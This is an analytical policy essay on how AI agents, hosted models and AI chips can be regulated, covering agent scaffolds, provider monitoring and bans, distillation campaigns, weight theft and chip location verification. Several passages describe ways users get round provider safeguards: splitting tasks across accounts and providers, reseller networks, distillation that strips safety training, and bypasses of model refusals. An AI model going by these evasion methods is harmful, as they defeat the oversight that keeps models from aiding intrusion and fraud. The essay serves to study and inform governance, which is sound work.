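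If the ability is in the weights, a developer that publishes a model trained for agentic work has published most of an agent. A rule that bans scaffolds but allows the weights would not cover the part that is hardest to make. A developer could leave agentic training out of its open models, as some researchers have left out dangerous biology, but would lose many of the customers who want a model to write software or run errands.

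### What the other million lines do

Commercial agents contain far more code than the cycle needs. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues examined the source code of eleven agents in *Harness Engineering* (2026) and put Codex at about 1.1 million lines and Claude Code at more than 500,000. Even the complete mini-SWE-agent package has about 5,000 lines, including its 100-line core. Barbaste and colleagues also wrote a working scaffold in 90 lines.

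Most of the extra code in the large products has little to do with solving the task. About three-fifths of OpenCode's, for example, is the apps and other software through which people use it. Another large part restrains the agent. Codex has rules about which commands may run, a second model that reviews requests for approval, and a sandbox that limits what the agent can reach on the computer. Mini-SWE-agent instead has limits on cost and the number of steps. A company would be reckless to give an agent its customer database without further safeguards, but a criminal may be willing to run one without them.

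The extra code also makes agents somewhat more reliable. Liu and Han found that, with one Qwen model, 11 of mini-SWE-agent's 45 attempts at the hardest problems ended because the history had grown too long for the model. Claude Code and OpenCode, which condense the history, lost at most one attempt this way, but they also failed most of the problems on which mini-SWE-agent's history grew too long.

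Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who teaches courses on AI, wrote in *Build an Autonomous Agent Using This Simple Recipe!* that a few lines of code produce a "highly autonomous, moderately capable, and highly unreliable agent". He added that practical agents need much more scaffolding. He was writing about models such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, and he expected later models to need less scaffolding.

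An agent's unreliability matters more for some crimes than for others. A fraudster who sends thousands of messages can tolerate an agent that fails half the time, but an intruder trying to stay hidden in a company's network for weeks can't, because a single clumsy command could expose the intrusion.

Even if a good agent required a million lines of code, the offender wouldn't have to write them. Codex, OpenCode and several other large scaffolds are open source. Anthropic develops Claude Code privately, but its source code was exposed in March 2026, and volunteers soon rebuilt its architecture in two other programming languages. Their version collected about 100,000 stars, or bookmarks, on the code-sharing site GitHub within days, according to Barbaste and colleagues. The argument's second premise is that the code is short and anyone can write it, but it would be enough that anyone can download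 it.

Systems of several agents need a lot of computing power, which nobody can download. In a typical design, one agent divides up a task and others work on the parts at the same time. Barbaste and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that such a system beat a single agent by 90.2% on an internal test of research tasks. The system used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. An offender can copy the code that coordinates the agents, but still has to pay for inference or own the chips to run the models.

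### Defining an agent in law

Scaffolds take so little code that people can't be stopped from having them, but a law could still punish people for using them. A law that bans or licenses scaffolds would first have to define an agent, which is difficult because the cycle an agent runs is so simple.

In *Mind The Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) compared how eleven frameworks from governments, international bodies and companies describe agentic AI. They found no widely adopted, binding legal definition and judged the existing descriptions both too broad and too narrow. For example, the European Data Protection Supervisor and a European Commission report reserve the term "agentic AI" for systems in which several agents work together. A ban using that definition would miss mini-SWE-agent, as well as Claude Code whenever it runs as a single agent.

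Other narrow definitions have similar loopholes. If the law defined an agent as software that acts without human approval, a user could approve every step without reading it. If the definition required a continuous loop, a programmer could have a person or a separate program start each round.

*What makes a harness a harness* (2026) proposes a definition for engineers with four conditions: a loop, tools, management of the model's context, and runtime controls such as asking before a destructive action. These conditions describe the products on the market well, but they would be perverse as a legal test because a developer could take its software outside the law by deleting the safety controls.

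A broad definition avoids these gaps but also covers ordinary software. Suppose the law covered any program that acts on a model's output and returns the result to the model. It would apply to a shop's chatbot that looks up orders, a code editor that runs tests, and an assistant that searches the web before it answers. Lawmakers could exempt such products one by one, but other developers could then make their software resemble the exempt products. A ban on publishing the code would also face the American constitutional objection that From the New World raised, and it would be awkward to ban a program short enough to print on a couple of pages.

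The European Union's AI Act avoids the problem by not defining "agent". *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) calls this a deliberate choice, since the Act regulates AI systems whatever their architecture and defines "AI system" broadly enough to include every agent. Such a broad definition works because the Act doesn't make a product illegal just for being an AI system, and its duties depend largely on what the system is for. A ban that used the same definition would outlaw a large part of the software industry.

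### The case for regulating the orchestration layer

Osmond and Jego draw a different lesson from the simplicity of the cycle. They argue that regulators should concentrate on the orchestration code, the permissions and the sandbox, because the loop and its permissions are what allow a model to act. A small, older model can change a database if someone gives it access, while a very large model that only writes text can't. The G7's guiding principles target the "most advanced" models, so they could miss a small model with such access.

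They are right about what lets a model act, but the scaffold comparisons suggest that how well it acts depends mostly on the model. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) adds a practical reason to regulate orchestration. This layer handles an agent's identity, permissions, human approvals and logs, so an auditor can learn a lot from it. The same paper warns that the layer can enforce only requirements that software can judge while the agent is running.

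Rules on orchestration suit organisations that use agents openly. A regulator could ask a hospital which patient records its agent can change, who approved that access and where the logs are. The hospital has little reason to redesign its software to escape a definition, and it would risk a lot by lying. Osmond and Jego complain that the AI Act doesn't settle who is responsible when a business puts someone else's open-weight model in a loop and connects it to a live database. A rule on orchestration could make that business responsible.

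It would do much less about a person who runs a downloaded model at home. That person can leave out the logs and approvals, and no auditor knows the agent exists. When the model stays on a company's servers, the company can at least see the requests and may restrict agents through its terms and checks.

A private agent needs more than a model and a scaffold, because the scaffold's 100 lines contain no passwords or credit and give the agent only the access its user already has. An agent with a shell on a laptop can rewrite every file there, but it needs a bank account to move money and a means of payment to rent a server. Banks and email providers already check who is using their services, and they can refuse a suspicious payment or block an account without knowing whether a person or a program is behind it.

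Offenders often have their own accounts or buy stolen ones, so these checks will stop some of them and only slow others down. An agent that is good at hacking could also break into accounts. Against that kind of misuse, Tencent's and Moonshot's efforts to weaken their models' hacking abilities before release probably matter more than any rule about scaffolds.

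## How well can a company enforce limits on a model it keeps on its own servers?

An agent that uses a model on a company's servers has to send every request to that company, which can read the request, refuse it or stop serving the customer. The argument that software restrictions are easy to evade is weakest here because the user never has a copy of the model's weights.

### What a provider can do

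A provider can check customers' identities before opening their accounts, and it can refuse customers from entire countries. Once people start using the model, the provider relies mainly on rate limits, monitoring, refusals and bans.

Closing accounts is routine. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that the company banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. The figure is hard to interpret because some banned users presumably opened new accounts, and nobody can count the violations Anthropic missed.

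Monitoring may catch misuse only after it has done harm. In July 2025 a criminal used Claude Code to steal personal data and demand ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. *Anthropic Disrupts AI-Powered Cyberattacks Automating Theft and Extortion Across Critical Sectors* (The Hacker News, 2025) reports that the criminal targeted at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. After these attacks, Anthropic disrupted the operation, built a classifier (an automated filter) to recognise similar behaviour, and shared technical details with partners.

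Refusals are also imperfect. Before Anthropic released Fable 5, government bodies, outside firms and its own staff spent thousands of hours trying to get round the model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that none of them found a method that worked across a wide range of hacking tasks. The company still expects someone to find one eventually, and it suspects no provider can make a model perfectly resistant. It therefore keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to study attempts and respond to them. When a provider fixes a weakness in a hosted model, the fix reaches every user.

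Providers must also decide whether to tell users when a safeguard is acting. Fable at first had some safeguards that users couldn't see, partly to enforce Anthropic's ban on using Claude to develop competing models. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* points out that such a ban is hard to enforce through the terms of service, which bind only people who care about complying. In a June statement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic said it had used hidden safeguards to release Fable quickly, because people can probe visible ones, which therefore take longer to get right. It apologised and made flagged requests switch visibly to an older model.

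Three months later, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI recommended something close to the hidden approach. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) advises providers to alter their responses subtly when they suspect that a customer is copying a model. That might work against someone who really is copying it, but a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing why.

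### What a provider cannot see

A provider can see what a user asks for but has to guess why. A suspected bypass of Fable's safeguards led to the government's order in June. Anthropic understood that the bypass was essentially a request for the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Security staff make such requests every day. A list of flaws helps a program's owner repair it but also helps an intruder break in, so the provider may learn nothing about the purpose from the wording of the request.

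A user can also split a task into parts that look harmless separately. If one provider receives all the parts, it may notice the pattern. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a request for careful data analysis, which looks ordinary until tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. The pattern is harder to spot when the requests go to several companies. The American agencies found that Chinese developers deliberately spread their requests this way, and they urged providers and cloud companies to compare records. Comparing records would reveal more, but it would also mean sharing information about customers who may have done nothing wrong.

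Resellers make it difficult for a company to know who is using its model. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, but grey-market resellers do. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed requests meant to copy Claude with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic closed one account, another replaced it.

A reseller's customers may not always know which model is answering them. Over ten days, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, according to an Anthropic report described in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. Each account averaged fewer than six requests per day, so a per-account cap would have caught very little. One request sent to Moonshot's Kimi models and passed on to Claude was about analyzing surveillance footage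 and was linked to the People's Liberation Army, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*.

### The order of June 12

Anthropic received the Commerce Department's order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at 5:21 pm Eastern time on June 12, 2026. The order barred even the company's foreign employees from using the models. Anthropic announced the same day that it was shutting off both models for everyone, though its other models stayed available.

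Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, reports that the company said it could not block only foreigners at short notice. A provider usually knows a customer's email address, payment details and rough location, but none of these establishes citizenship. A Canadian engineer working in Texas looks much the same to the provider as an American colleague. A business customer may also let hundreds of employees use one account.

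Selective access became possible once the government named organisations instead of nationalities. On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter, which let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again and covered their foreign employees as well as Anthropic's. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had produced "significant progress", according to Fortune (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet, reports that the decision followed several weeks of talks about limiting misuse of the models for hacking.

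Anthropic was able to withdraw the models within hours and reopen one to a short list of vetted organisations two weeks later, but it never managed to sort its users by nationality. With several months' notice it might have asked customers for passports, as banks do, but that would have driven many away and done little about resellers. A government that wants a quick restriction on a hosted model may therefore have to accept a total one, which is expensive when the model has hundreds of millions of users.

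A total withdrawal also covers only the withdrawn model. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order, so customers who had just lost Fable could download an alternative. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, describe the release as a response to the order. A developer can't train a model overnight, so the order probably influenced the marketing more than the release.

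### Is access an export?

The Commerce Department's power to issue the order is disputed. Export law clearly applies when a company ships a chip abroad. The department extended it to cases where a foreigner sends a request to an American server and receives an answer, treating the exchange as a release of controlled technology.

Mayer Brown finds this hard to reconcile with the department's earlier position. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, its Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that using cloud software remotely is not an export if the user doesn't receive the underlying technology or source code. Fable's foreign users had received answers but not the weights. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the bureau regulate remote access to controlled items. The firm takes the bill as a sign that the bureau lacked this power, although legislators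 sometimes write a law just to settle doubt about whether a power already exists.

The order relied on a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a rule against exports that might reach foreign military intelligence services. Mayer Brown accepts that Mythos's reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for the military intelligence concern. But the rule applies to particular countries, including China and Russia, and the department used it to require a licence for foreigners everywhere.

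The Commerce Department often sends private letters telling a company that it needs a licence for particular customers, especially for chip sales to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). No letter before this order had covered every foreigner in the world. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that it exceeded the department's authority.

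Mayer Brown warns that the department's theory, if right, could reach many other online services, especially security tools that find weaknesses in software. If the theory is wrong, the government would need a new law or the provider's cooperation to restrict who may use a hosted model. The technical means of enforcement would be the same either way.

### Copying a model through its answers

A provider can keep a model's weights secret, but it has to give customers the model's answers. A competitor can collect these answers in bulk and train another model on them, a process called distillation. The new model often gains the original's abilities without its safeguards. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but Anthropic and OpenAI object when competitors distil theirs without permission.

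In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted over 150,000 exchanges by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 13 million by MiniMax, an average of roughly 700 per account across the three. Anthropic discovered MiniMax's campaign while it was still under way. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to that model within 24 hours.

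OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, describes a smaller campaign. The operators wanted the record a model writes while working through a task, which OpenAI withholds from users. On July 24 and 25, the company logged 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 users, about four each. It found related activity among more than 15,000 users and had stopped the campaign by July 28, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. The attempts did not always succeed, and the operators did not break OpenAI's encryption or get into its databases.

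OpenAI attributed the core of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) noted that OpenAI offered no hard evidence. Moonshot had denied in July that Kimi K3 came from distillation. But the American agencies name six Chinese developers and say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. If so, Moonshot worked fast, since Fable was new in June and was unavailable for more than two weeks, and Kimi K3 came out in July.

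How much distillation helped these companies is less clear than how often they tried it. The agencies call it the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* judges that the exchanges Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek would have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model, though Moonshot and MiniMax had used Claude much more broadly. The number of exchanges is a crude measure of the benefit, because a small set of difficult, well-chosen problems may improve a model more than millions of routine ones. Reuters's sources attributed the delays to GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4 partly to American defences against distillation, which suggests that Z.ai and Moonshot had come to depend on it to some extent.

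Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls, because collecting answers on a large scale and training on them both require advanced chips. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, since it competes with the companies it accuses of distillation and has long supported chip controls, but distilling a model does require a training run.

### The defences of October 2026

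Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 12, 2026) reported early evidence that new methods had reduced the amount of data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99%. The company focused on protecting Claude's reasoning, which distillers value more than its final answers. It restricted the movement of reasoning between accounts and used a two-stage classifier to block attempts to extract it. Persistent offenders faced bans, lower usage limits and charges for blocked requests.

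Even a 90% reduction is large, although it leaves distillers with ten times as much data as a 99% reduction would. The estimate is Anthropic's own and can't include distillers it hasn't noticed. It also concerns reasoning, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, so it doesn't show how many ordinary answers distillers still collect.

The classifier wrongly flags less than 0.1% of legitimate use. If that means individual requests, it could still block up to a thousand of every million legitimate requests. Anthropic also turned away trillions of tokens of traffic and lost the revenue from them. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a help page for developers, says that some legitimate software will need changes, including scaffolds that condense a long history. Anthropic applied the new restrictions first to recently opened accounts, where it had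 found the most abuse, and then to every account that used its newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

OpenAI responded to the July campaign by banning or restricting fraudulent accounts, tightening its signup process and fixing the weakness that had exposed its models' reasoning. In February it had told a congressional committee that distillation had persisted and become more sophisticated despite its earlier crackdowns, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of unfairly extracting results from US AI models*.

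Distillers can also get answers by buying records of conversations from legitimate users, and Martindale (2026) points out in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that a provider can hardly prevent this. Or they can turn to a provider with weaker protections, which is why Anthropic has asked other model companies and cloud platforms to adopt similar defences, according to Zhou. Each company that does so gives up some paying customers, and a company with a weaker model may feel it has less to protect.

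### Stealing the weights

A thief who stole the weights would get the whole model, while a distiller gets a partial imitation after another training run. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, is still the most detailed public assessment of the risk of theft. It identifies 38 ways to attack a developer, from bribing staff to exploiting software flaws, and defines five levels of security. The lowest is meant to stop amateurs, and the highest to withstand the most capable states when they make the theft a priority. The report concludes that protecting weights against such states would take much more investment over several years. It recommends keeping copies on a few tightly controlled systems and giving fewer people access to them. That is difficult for a popular model, which runs in many data centres at once.

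The best-known leaks involved people who had legitimate access to the model's weights. Meta gave its first Llama model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted the weights on a public file-sharing network. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked an older model. These cases show that a developer's own security is not enough once it shares the weights with a partner, but not that an outsider can break into a leading developer's servers.

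Publicly known cases may be poor evidence about theft by states, because a state that stole a model would have good reason to use it quietly, and the developer might never find out.

### How long the limits last

People can also get around a limit on a hosted model without stealing the model. Anthropic accuses Z.ai of extracting hacking abilities from leading American models to develop GLM-5.3. The Tribune reports that a US evaluator judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking to date. People who download it don't need an account that Anthropic or OpenAI could close.

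Limits on an API can keep a dangerous ability from determined users only while the weights stay secret and no open-weight model is comparably capable. Epoch AI's latest estimate suggests that open-weight models may catch up within months, but even a few months can be valuable. The first organisations to regain access to Mythos 5 in June were American ones that run and defend critical infrastructure. They could use it to look for weaknesses in their own systems before attackers had an equally capable model.

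## Why are AI chips considered harder to get around?

An open-weight model can catch up with a closed one only if its developer has enough AI chips to train it, so controls on chips can take effect before any dangerous weights exist. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* argues that chips are easier to control than anything else a developer needs, because governments can detect them, withhold them and measure their computing power, and because few companies can supply them.

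### Four properties of compute

The paper compares compute with the data and algorithms that go into a model, and with the trained model that comes out.

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to detect | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Easy to withhold | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Easy to measure | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | High |

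The ratings are judgments, and the last column combines two very different cases, private and published model weights. Only tens of organisations train leading models, and each can withhold weights that it keeps on its own servers. For published weights, the ratings for withholding and concentration should both be lower.

Compute is easy to detect because it is bulky. A cluster for training a leading model has tens of thousands of chips with fast connections between them. The building can cover several football fields and cost several billion dollars, and its owner needs permits and a lot of electricity. The paper cites an estimate that only about 140 data centres in the world had more than 100 megawatts of power capacity in 2023. By contrast, a dataset, an algorithm or a set of weights can be stored on an ordinary drive where no outsider would notice it.

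An owner could still hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, although the paper reported no known AI supercomputer hidden underground as of 2024. Finding the building also doesn't reveal what its chips are doing.

Compute is easy to withhold because whoever has a chip can disconnect it or lock a user out. A hacker who breaks into a data centre can use its chips only until the owner notices, but one who steals a model's weights keeps them. Two people also can't use the same computing power at the same time, whereas they can each use a copy of the same file. The paper's historical example of information that is hard to control is RSA, an encryption method that the US government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s.

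A regulator can measure compute by counting chips and looking up how fast each type calculates, how much memory it has and how quickly it exchanges data with other chips. The number of chips and their specifications limit what a cluster could train in a given time. A developer also needs talented researchers, but nobody can measure talent as precisely, and civil liberties rightly limit how far a government can control it.

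Compute is an imperfect measure of what a model can do, because better algorithms let developers train equally capable models on fewer chips. A fixed limit in FLOP therefore permits more capable models over time.

### What a large training run needs

Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in China's draft export controls. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the number format commonly used for training. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so a reasonable assumption is 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second. The work then comes to:

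10²⁶ FLOP ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per chip) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds

A developer who wants to finish in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, needs roughly 32,000 chips. An eight-chip Nvidia server draws 10.2 kilowatts, or nearly 1.3 kilowatts per chip. The table also assumes a price of $40,000 per chip.

| Chips | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP | Power for the servers | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
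| 32,000 | 90 days | 41 megawatts | $1.3 billion |
| 1,000 | 8 years | 1.3 megawatts | $40 million |
| 8 | 990 years | 10 kilowatts | $320,000 |

The largest cluster would be hard to hide because it would use about as much electricity as 30,000 American homes, not counting cooling and networking. A developer could put 1,000 chips in an ordinary commercial building, but training would take so long that the model would be far out of date by the time it was ready. Eight chips draw only about as much power as a home charger for an electric car. That is far too few for a training run of this size, though it may be enough to run a finished model.

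Electricity use doesn't prove that a site is training AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 kinds of hardware control by how ready the technology is. Power monitoring can already find large clusters, and infrared images can reveal the heat of an undeclared data centre. But climate simulations and other heavy computing look much the same from outside, and no published study reports how often such monitoring would raise a false alarm.

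Leading training runs have become much easier to spot. BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training, according to Ansari. The 32,000-chip run would use about 270 times as much. Ansari reports that the compute used in leading runs has doubled roughly every six months. Training a model that only matches last year's gets harder to spot, because newer chips each do more work and better algorithms need less computation.

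By October 2026, Chinese developers' largest training runs had used about a fifth of 10²⁶ FLOP. On the same assumptions, a run of that size would need 6,400 chips for 90 days and about 8 megawatts of power. The facility would still be industrial, but much less conspicuous than a 41-megawatt one.

A developer could also try to split a training run among many small sites. Ansari reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters this way, using chips on different continents linked by ordinary internet connections. Kimi K3 has at least about 200 times as many parameters, so the method is still far from being able to train a leading model in secret, but it is improving quickly.

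*AI 2040: Plan A* estimates that about 99% of AI-relevant compute sits in large data centres. If this is right, inspectors could cover nearly all of it without visiting homes or small offices. The remaining 1% would still amount to 100,000 chips for every ten million in the world, three times as many as the 90-day run needs. Chips in many small clusters are hard to combine for training, but each cluster could run existing models.

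### Who makes the chips

A leading AI chip requires specialised machines, a factory, memory and a design, and a few companies dominate each of these stages.

ASML, a Dutch company, is the only commercial supplier of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. These machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. TSMC in Taiwan uses them to make most of the world's advanced AI chips. In 2020, TSMC had about 90% of contract manufacturing for chips of the 10-nanometre generation or newer, and Samsung had the rest. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor.

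In the early 2020s, Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs, the most common type of AI chip. Its share of all AI chips was smaller because Google and Amazon design their own. But both companies rely on TSMC to make their chips, so there is less competition in manufacturing than in design.

Only a few companies make AI chips and the machines used to produce them, so a buyer who can't get chips from the usual suppliers can't easily go elsewhere. A new factory takes years to build and needs machines from those same few companies.

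The United States doesn't control most of this supply chain by itself. The lithography machines come from the Netherlands and most of the chips from Taiwan, so American controls depend on other governments cooperating or on pressuring their companies. ASML, the Dutch manufacturer, doesn't sell EUV machines to China, but it does sell older ones. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue in 2026. Under the Match Act, a bill before Congress in December, American officials would first negotiate with allies about chipmaking equipment and then impose controls on foreign companies.

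The chip supply chain may also become less concentrated. In September 2025, Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reported that China was trying to triple its production of AI chips within a year. Some experts think manufacturers could make advanced chips without EUV machines, though much less efficiently. Ansari warns that the period in which a few suppliers can enforce hardware controls is getting shorter, while some of those controls still need years of research.

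### Which controls exist

Hardware controls range from rules that have been in force for years to circuits that nobody has built.

| Control | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Export licences | In force |
| Cloud providers' records and customer checks | In use, but separate at each provider |
| Inspections | Feasible now; Nvidia checks some customers' sites |
| Registry of chips | Design that needs little new technology |
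| Location verification | Tested on H100s; Nvidia requires a version from some customers |
| Attestation | On sale for cloud security, but unproven against a hostile owner |
| Licences and off-switches in the chip | Designs without a working prototype |

The main control in force is the American export licence. Since October 2022, the Commerce Department has restricted sales to China of chips above certain performance thresholds and has extended the restrictions to chipmaking equipment.

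In January 2026 the department relaxed its policy on the H200, a chip one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and began to consider sales to Chinese customers case by case. The exporter must show that the buyer checks its own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they leave. Testing can catch a chip that is more powerful than its maker claims. The customer checks are weaker because they depend on what the buyer does after the chips arrive.

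Eastland reports that Nvidia had stopped selling H200s under these licences by November. Congress may tighten the policy further with the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months and give Congress a larger role in reviewing changes to the export rules.

Evasion undermines a chip licence less than a licence for model weights, because each smuggled chip adds only one chip to the supply, while a single leaked model can be copied for everyone. A government can also tighten its policy and stop the next shipment. Buyers keep the chips they already have, but they need new ones to keep up with leading developers.

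An export licence is weak because it applies at the moment of sale. Ansari points out that export controls rely on officials to confirm who uses a chip later, notice when it moves through a third country and stop restricted companies from renting it remotely. The licence itself does not enable them to do any of this.

In November 2026 the Commerce Department responded by requiring licences to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, which it considers to have a higher risk of diversion. Richard Rudometkin, an executive at a company that sells servers in Malaysia, accepted the aim but said customers who had already passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance" (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

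### Registration and inspection

Cloud companies already keep much of the information a regulator would want. To bill their customers, they record which chips each customer uses, for how many hours and with how much networking. They can also suspend a customer who breaks the rules. But each company sees only the work done on its own service, so a customer could divide a large project among several providers and none of them would see all of it. Companies that own their chips don't appear in any cloud provider's records.

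President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required US companies to report computing clusters that could exceed 10²⁰ operations per second and had fast internal networking. In the usual training format, 32,000 H100s have a combined peak of only about 3 × 10¹⁹, so by that measure the cluster in the 90-day example would have fallen below the threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari thinks the rule still showed that governments can administer such reporting, although no one tested how accurate the reports would be if companies had reason to lie.

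A registry would give each chip a unique identifier, and owners would record every transfer from the factory until the chip was destroyed. Registration could begin at the factories, because fewer than two dozen made chips of the most advanced generations in 2023. The registry would depend on honest entries, so inspectors would need to compare the records with the chips on site.

Inspection requires no new technology. A team can visit a data centre, count its servers and check serial numbers. Nvidia already visits customers to verify that its products are where they should be. The usual model for international inspection is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which combines records of nuclear material with visits, cameras and satellite images.

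Inspections take a lot of labour, and inspectors see only what is there on the day. A 90-day training run on 32,000 chips could start and finish between two annual inspections. Inspectors would still find the chips unless the owner moved them, so counting hardware is easier than checking how the owner used it.

### Checking where a chip is

Location verification could tell officials between visits whether a chip has left the country where it is supposed to be. The most common proposal measures how long a chip takes to answer a message:

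1. A server at a known location sends the chip an unpredictable number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that only it holds and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature, which identifies the chip, and measures the time the exchange took.

A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server messages a chip and receives its answer 5 milliseconds later, the signal spent at most 2.5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is within 500 kilometres of the server. Radio signals travel through air about one and a half times as fast, so a strict inspector might allow for 750 kilometres.

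For example, a company might say that its chips are in Kuala Lumpur when they are in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away. Over fibre, a chip in Shenzhen would need at least 25 milliseconds to respond to a server in Kuala Lumpur. The company could delay the response to make the chip seem further away, but it couldn't get the response there any sooner to make the chip seem closer.

A slow response proves very little, because network equipment and indirect cable routes can make a chip in the right building take longer than 5 milliseconds to respond. The method is also imprecise near borders. For instance, a 500-kilometre circle around Hanoi includes part of southern China, so officials would need a server closer to the data centre and a faster response.

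Satellite navigation wouldn't solve this problem, because its signals are too weak to reach chips inside a data centre and are easy to fake. The delay method shows only that the chip is within a certain distance, which is less than satellite navigation would reveal. According to Transformer, researchers have demonstrated the delay method on Nvidia's H100.

The cost is probably small. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, estimated that the system would need 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Ansari cites another estimate of less than $1 million over several years for several dozen servers. Even $12.5 million would buy only about 300 H100s. The demonstration on H100s used Google's existing cloud servers, which suggests that officials might not need to install many of their own.

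Estimates of how long it would take vary more. Critics say major changes to a chip's architecture take two or three years. Supporters answer that Nvidia's chips already contain the necessary key, and the think tank estimates that companies could introduce the system in as little as six months.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require location verification for advanced chips that leave the United States. The bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to impose the requirement.

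The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed its version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. The vote was 42 to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). The bill would also require chipmakers to share credible information about possible diversion and the department to study further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

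By November the Senate had put the Act into its version of the annual defence bill. The Trump administration had discussed the chip measures with lawmakers but not endorsed them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland, citing unnamed sources, reports that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed on December 3 to include the Act in the final package. The package still had to pass Congress, but the Act was likely to become law because Congress has passed the defence bill every year for half a century.

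Eastland describes the final measure as requiring either location tracking or inventory monitoring. Its effectiveness will depend heavily on how the Commerce Department interprets inventory monitoring. A signed answer from a chip within a few milliseconds is good evidence of its location, while an inventory could be little more than a list the customer fills in.

The chip industry opposed the bill for most of the bill's history. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association and another trade group called the bill's tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a technical review before any legislation. Nvidia said the next month that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could exploit them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). Transformer replied that location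 verification requires neither a kill switch nor a backdoor. It suggested that Nvidia was really worried about losing the trust of foreign customers, who might then turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei.

Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* raises a related objection, comparing the bill to the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption chip that had a way in for the US government. A researcher at AT&T found a major flaw in it in 1994, and only one commercial phone ever used it. The comparison is a useful warning about adding hidden access to a chip. But it applies better to remote off-switches than to checks that only require a chip to sign a number, because those checks don't let the government read the chip's data or turn it off.

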